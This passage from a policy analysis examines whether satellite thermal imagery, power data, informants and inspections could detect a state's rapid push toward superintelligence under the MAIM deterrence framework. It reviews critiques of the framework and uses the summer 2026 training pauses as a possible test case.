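The claim that the sites are known is the safest, at least for the largest American sites. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that frontier AI development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and too hot to put underground easily. Jason Ross Arnold, in his AI Frontiers critique, objects that development will be spread over many laboratories and worksites, which would stretch the intelligence services watching them. Spreading the work would also make a dash harder to detect at each site. If an owner divided the extra load evenly among ten sites,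 each would show a tenth of the rise.

A dash visibly changes a data center when new machines appear in the yard, and usually when a hall starts up, but it may cause no visible change if it uses chips that were already busy. That last case matters because the dash MAIM's defenders most want to deter could run on such chips. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors halting frontier AI development, quotes Hendrycks's example of a red line: thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, which he calls an "intelligence recursion". He expects it to take months and to be discernible.

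But much of that work would be running finished models, which a data center also does when it answers customers. An owner could move chips from customers to automated researchers with almost no change in the heat the site gives off. So a satellite would probably miss the recursion, though a spy inside the company might well notice it.

Arnold adds that chips and data centers may be poor measures of progress, because a new algorithm can matter as much as new hardware. His example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 and needed far less infrastructure than comparable American models. A similar improvement could shorten a dash without changing anything outside the building.

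The two sides disagree about how long a dash to superintelligence would take. MIRI considers it plausible that recursive AI development would move too fast for a rival to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja describe this as an objection about days or weeks, and reply that most projections give months to years, which would leave plenty of time. Delaney, in a review of the debate titled *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, argues that very fast progress would catch the rival unawares, while with very slow progress the leader may never pull far enough ahead to be a threat. In Delaney's view, a rival probably has time to notice a dash that takes months to years, unless a breakthrough causes a sudden jump.

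In Case B, whether the warning comes in time depends on which side of this disagreement is right. A year-long effort would leave ample warning on almost any schedule of satellite passes, but a ten-day effort would leave none. In Case A, the length of the effort matters much less for satellites, because the signal would stay below their detection limit throughout.

Nobody can say with confidence how long a dash to plan for. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists the "breakout time" for dangerous AI activities as an open question. Breakout time is roughly how long a state would need to get from crossing a limit to having the capability the limit was meant to prevent. The 42 days in the example are therefore an assumption, as is any estimate of warning time based on them.

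The day the dash starts is uncertain too. MIRI and Delaney both describe "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps so small that none of them justifies a response. If the owner of a growing site opened one more hall every month, observers would see the growth they had learned to expect. Their baseline would rise with each new hall, so no image would show the day the dash began.

Analysts would have to interpret what they see correctly. Arnold gives the example of American officials who notice China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. Sabotage based on that mistake could start a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang saw the danger and called for ways to tell destabilizing projects from acceptable use, but Arnold doubts that either government would distinguish them both accurately and quickly.

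Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but argue that any race to superintelligence would have this problem, with or without MAIM. They may be right, but that doesn't make satellite images easier to interpret. Under the illustrative error rates used earlier, a single satellite alarm had about a 0.24% chance of indicating a real dash.

Delaney says influential people in China appear more skeptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If the skeptics are wrong, Chinese analysts could also describe an American site accurately but misread its importance.

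**Enough time remains to act.** A government with ambiguous evidence can attack or wait for something clearer, and Arnold argues that the fear of being too late pushes it toward attacking. By the calculation above, one more usable look takes 10 days with passes every 4 days, and 2.5 days with daily passes. Frequent coverage therefore lets a government wait for clearer evidence with less risk of being too late, which is perhaps the best argument for buying it.

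Hendrycks and Khoja propose that a government act before it is certain, using an escalation ladder that starts with milder measures, so that a rival learns early that it is near a line and has a chance to stop. Starting with milder measures makes a mistake less harmful. A government could reasonably ask a rival about a hall on the evidence of one image, though destroying the hall on that evidence would be reckless. But at the false-alarm rate in the earlier example, 75 sites would produce nearly four false alarms a week. A rival that received four inquiries a week about its new halls would soon stop taking them seriously.

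MIRI proposes moving the red line to an earlier stage that is easier to monitor, such as the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. Satellites are much better suited to this, because construction is slow and easy to see. Hendrycks and Khoja also allow for earlier lines with wider safety margins. MIRI acknowledges that an earlier line would delay some of AI's other benefits. A limit on building would also give no warning about the chips already installed, which are the ones a dash would use.

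### What the verification literature leaves to others

Researchers who study how to verify AI agreements mostly rely on methods other than satellite images of known sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out six layers of verification, each meant to provide evidence on its own: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. It lists satellite images among the "less robust mechanisms" that could supplement these six.

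The same report covers only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. A dash of a few weeks is shorter than that, so even this far more intrusive system might need changes to catch one in time.

Seven of the eight agreement proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include on-site inspectors to monitor sites already under supervision. The full regime they describe adds measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared work to check that it matches the owner's description. If doubts remain, the chips can be switched off.

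A power meter at the site would record a rise in Case A, but it would still measure only the load. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that temporary access to the code could help inspectors interpret the readings, because they would know what load each kind of work produces. It also proposes "compute accounting", in which a data center keeps a register of what its chips did and shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden training run. This method suits Case A because it tracks how the chips' time was used.

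Most of these tools do not yet exist in a form that would withstand a determined state, and according to both reports they will need much more research. Inspections and human sources are closer to ready. *Mechanisms* stresses that physical access can often replace missing technology, and predicts that whistleblower programs and interviews will be effective because they have strong precedents.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts methods by how much the monitored country has to cooperate, which is the relevant distinction for a state without an agreement. The table applies this distinction to a dash.

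| Method | What it could add during a dash | Needs the rival's consent |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | New machines, or a hall that starts up | No |
| Grid data obtained by espionage | The site's load, including a rise in Case A | No |
| Whistleblowers and informants | What the chips are being used for | No |
| Power sensors at the site | The load, continuously, for comparison with declared work | Yes |
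| Inspectors | Whether the work matches the declaration | Yes |

The paper warns that energy readings may be too coarse to reveal anything but large violations. It describes infrared imaging as particularly promising, but for a different task: finding concealed data centers by checking whether a building gives off unexplained heat.

Its definition of an early warning is stricter than the one in the calculation above, because the warning must come before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. By day 35 of a 42-day dash, the violator may already have most of what it wanted, so a warning then could count as late even with 7 days left.

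Inspectors would resolve many of the doubts that satellite images leave, but a state must first get its rival to admit them. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state can threaten to respond to a crossed red line only if it can detect the crossing, which would require the inspections that the threat was supposed to secure. A state could avoid this problem by threatening assets unrelated to dangerous AI, but MIRI considers that approach unprecedented and in need of further study.

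Human sources don't have this problem, and they combine well with images. Suppose an informant reports that a company has cleared a hall for an urgent project, and the government therefore accepts one confirming image instead of three. With passes every 4 days, the government would reach its judgment on day 15 instead of day 35. That saves 20 days, nearly as much as switching to daily passes, and the informant may also know the purpose of the work. Evidence from inside is even more valuable because a site's owner can reduce or imitate many outside signs of activity.

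### The training pauses of summer 2026

There is no confirmed dash to test this on, but in the summer of 2026 two companies announced that they had delayed or paused training. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks. The end of a pause resembles the start of a dash because in both cases a company moves many chips to a demanding new job on a particular day.

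It is unclear whether anyone has looked for either pause in satellite images. In principle, the test would cost little. An analyst would pick a site where the held run was due to take place, collect night thermal images from before and after August 28, and compare the buildings with others nearby. ECOSTRESS and Landsat images are free, and their archives would still hold any that the satellites took that month. Sharper images would exist only if a customer had ordered them at the time.

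The weakness of the test is that a company can hold back a run without switching off the chips. OpenAI had every reason to give the chips other work, such as smaller experiments or customers' requests. Take a site with 300 megawatts of IT capacity that would draw 270 megawatts during the held run:

- If the chips sat idle at 12% of their rated power, the site would draw 36 megawatts before the run began. Its load would then rise more than sevenfold, which a sharp thermal image should show easily.
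- If the chips handled heavy customer traffic at 80%, the site would draw 240 megawatts. The rise would be 12.5%, well within the ordinary variation of a site that serves customers.
- If the chips ran other training jobs, or filler arithmetic kept the load level, the rise could be zero.

Anthropic's pause would be even harder to find, because a company that stops using some training tasks can continue with others on the same chips, perhaps on the same day.

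August 28 also falls near the end of summer, when nights in Texas and Ohio begin to cool and operators adjust their fans, so a before-and-after comparison would mix the effects of the pause ending with those of the changing season.

Flat images could therefore mean either that the load didn't change or that the satellites missed the change. The company's power records for those weeks would show which. If the records showed a large rise on August 28 and the images didn't, thermal satellites would have failed a fair test. If the records were also flat, the end of the pause would be a documented example of Case A, in which a company starts its largest planned run and the site draws no more power than the week before.
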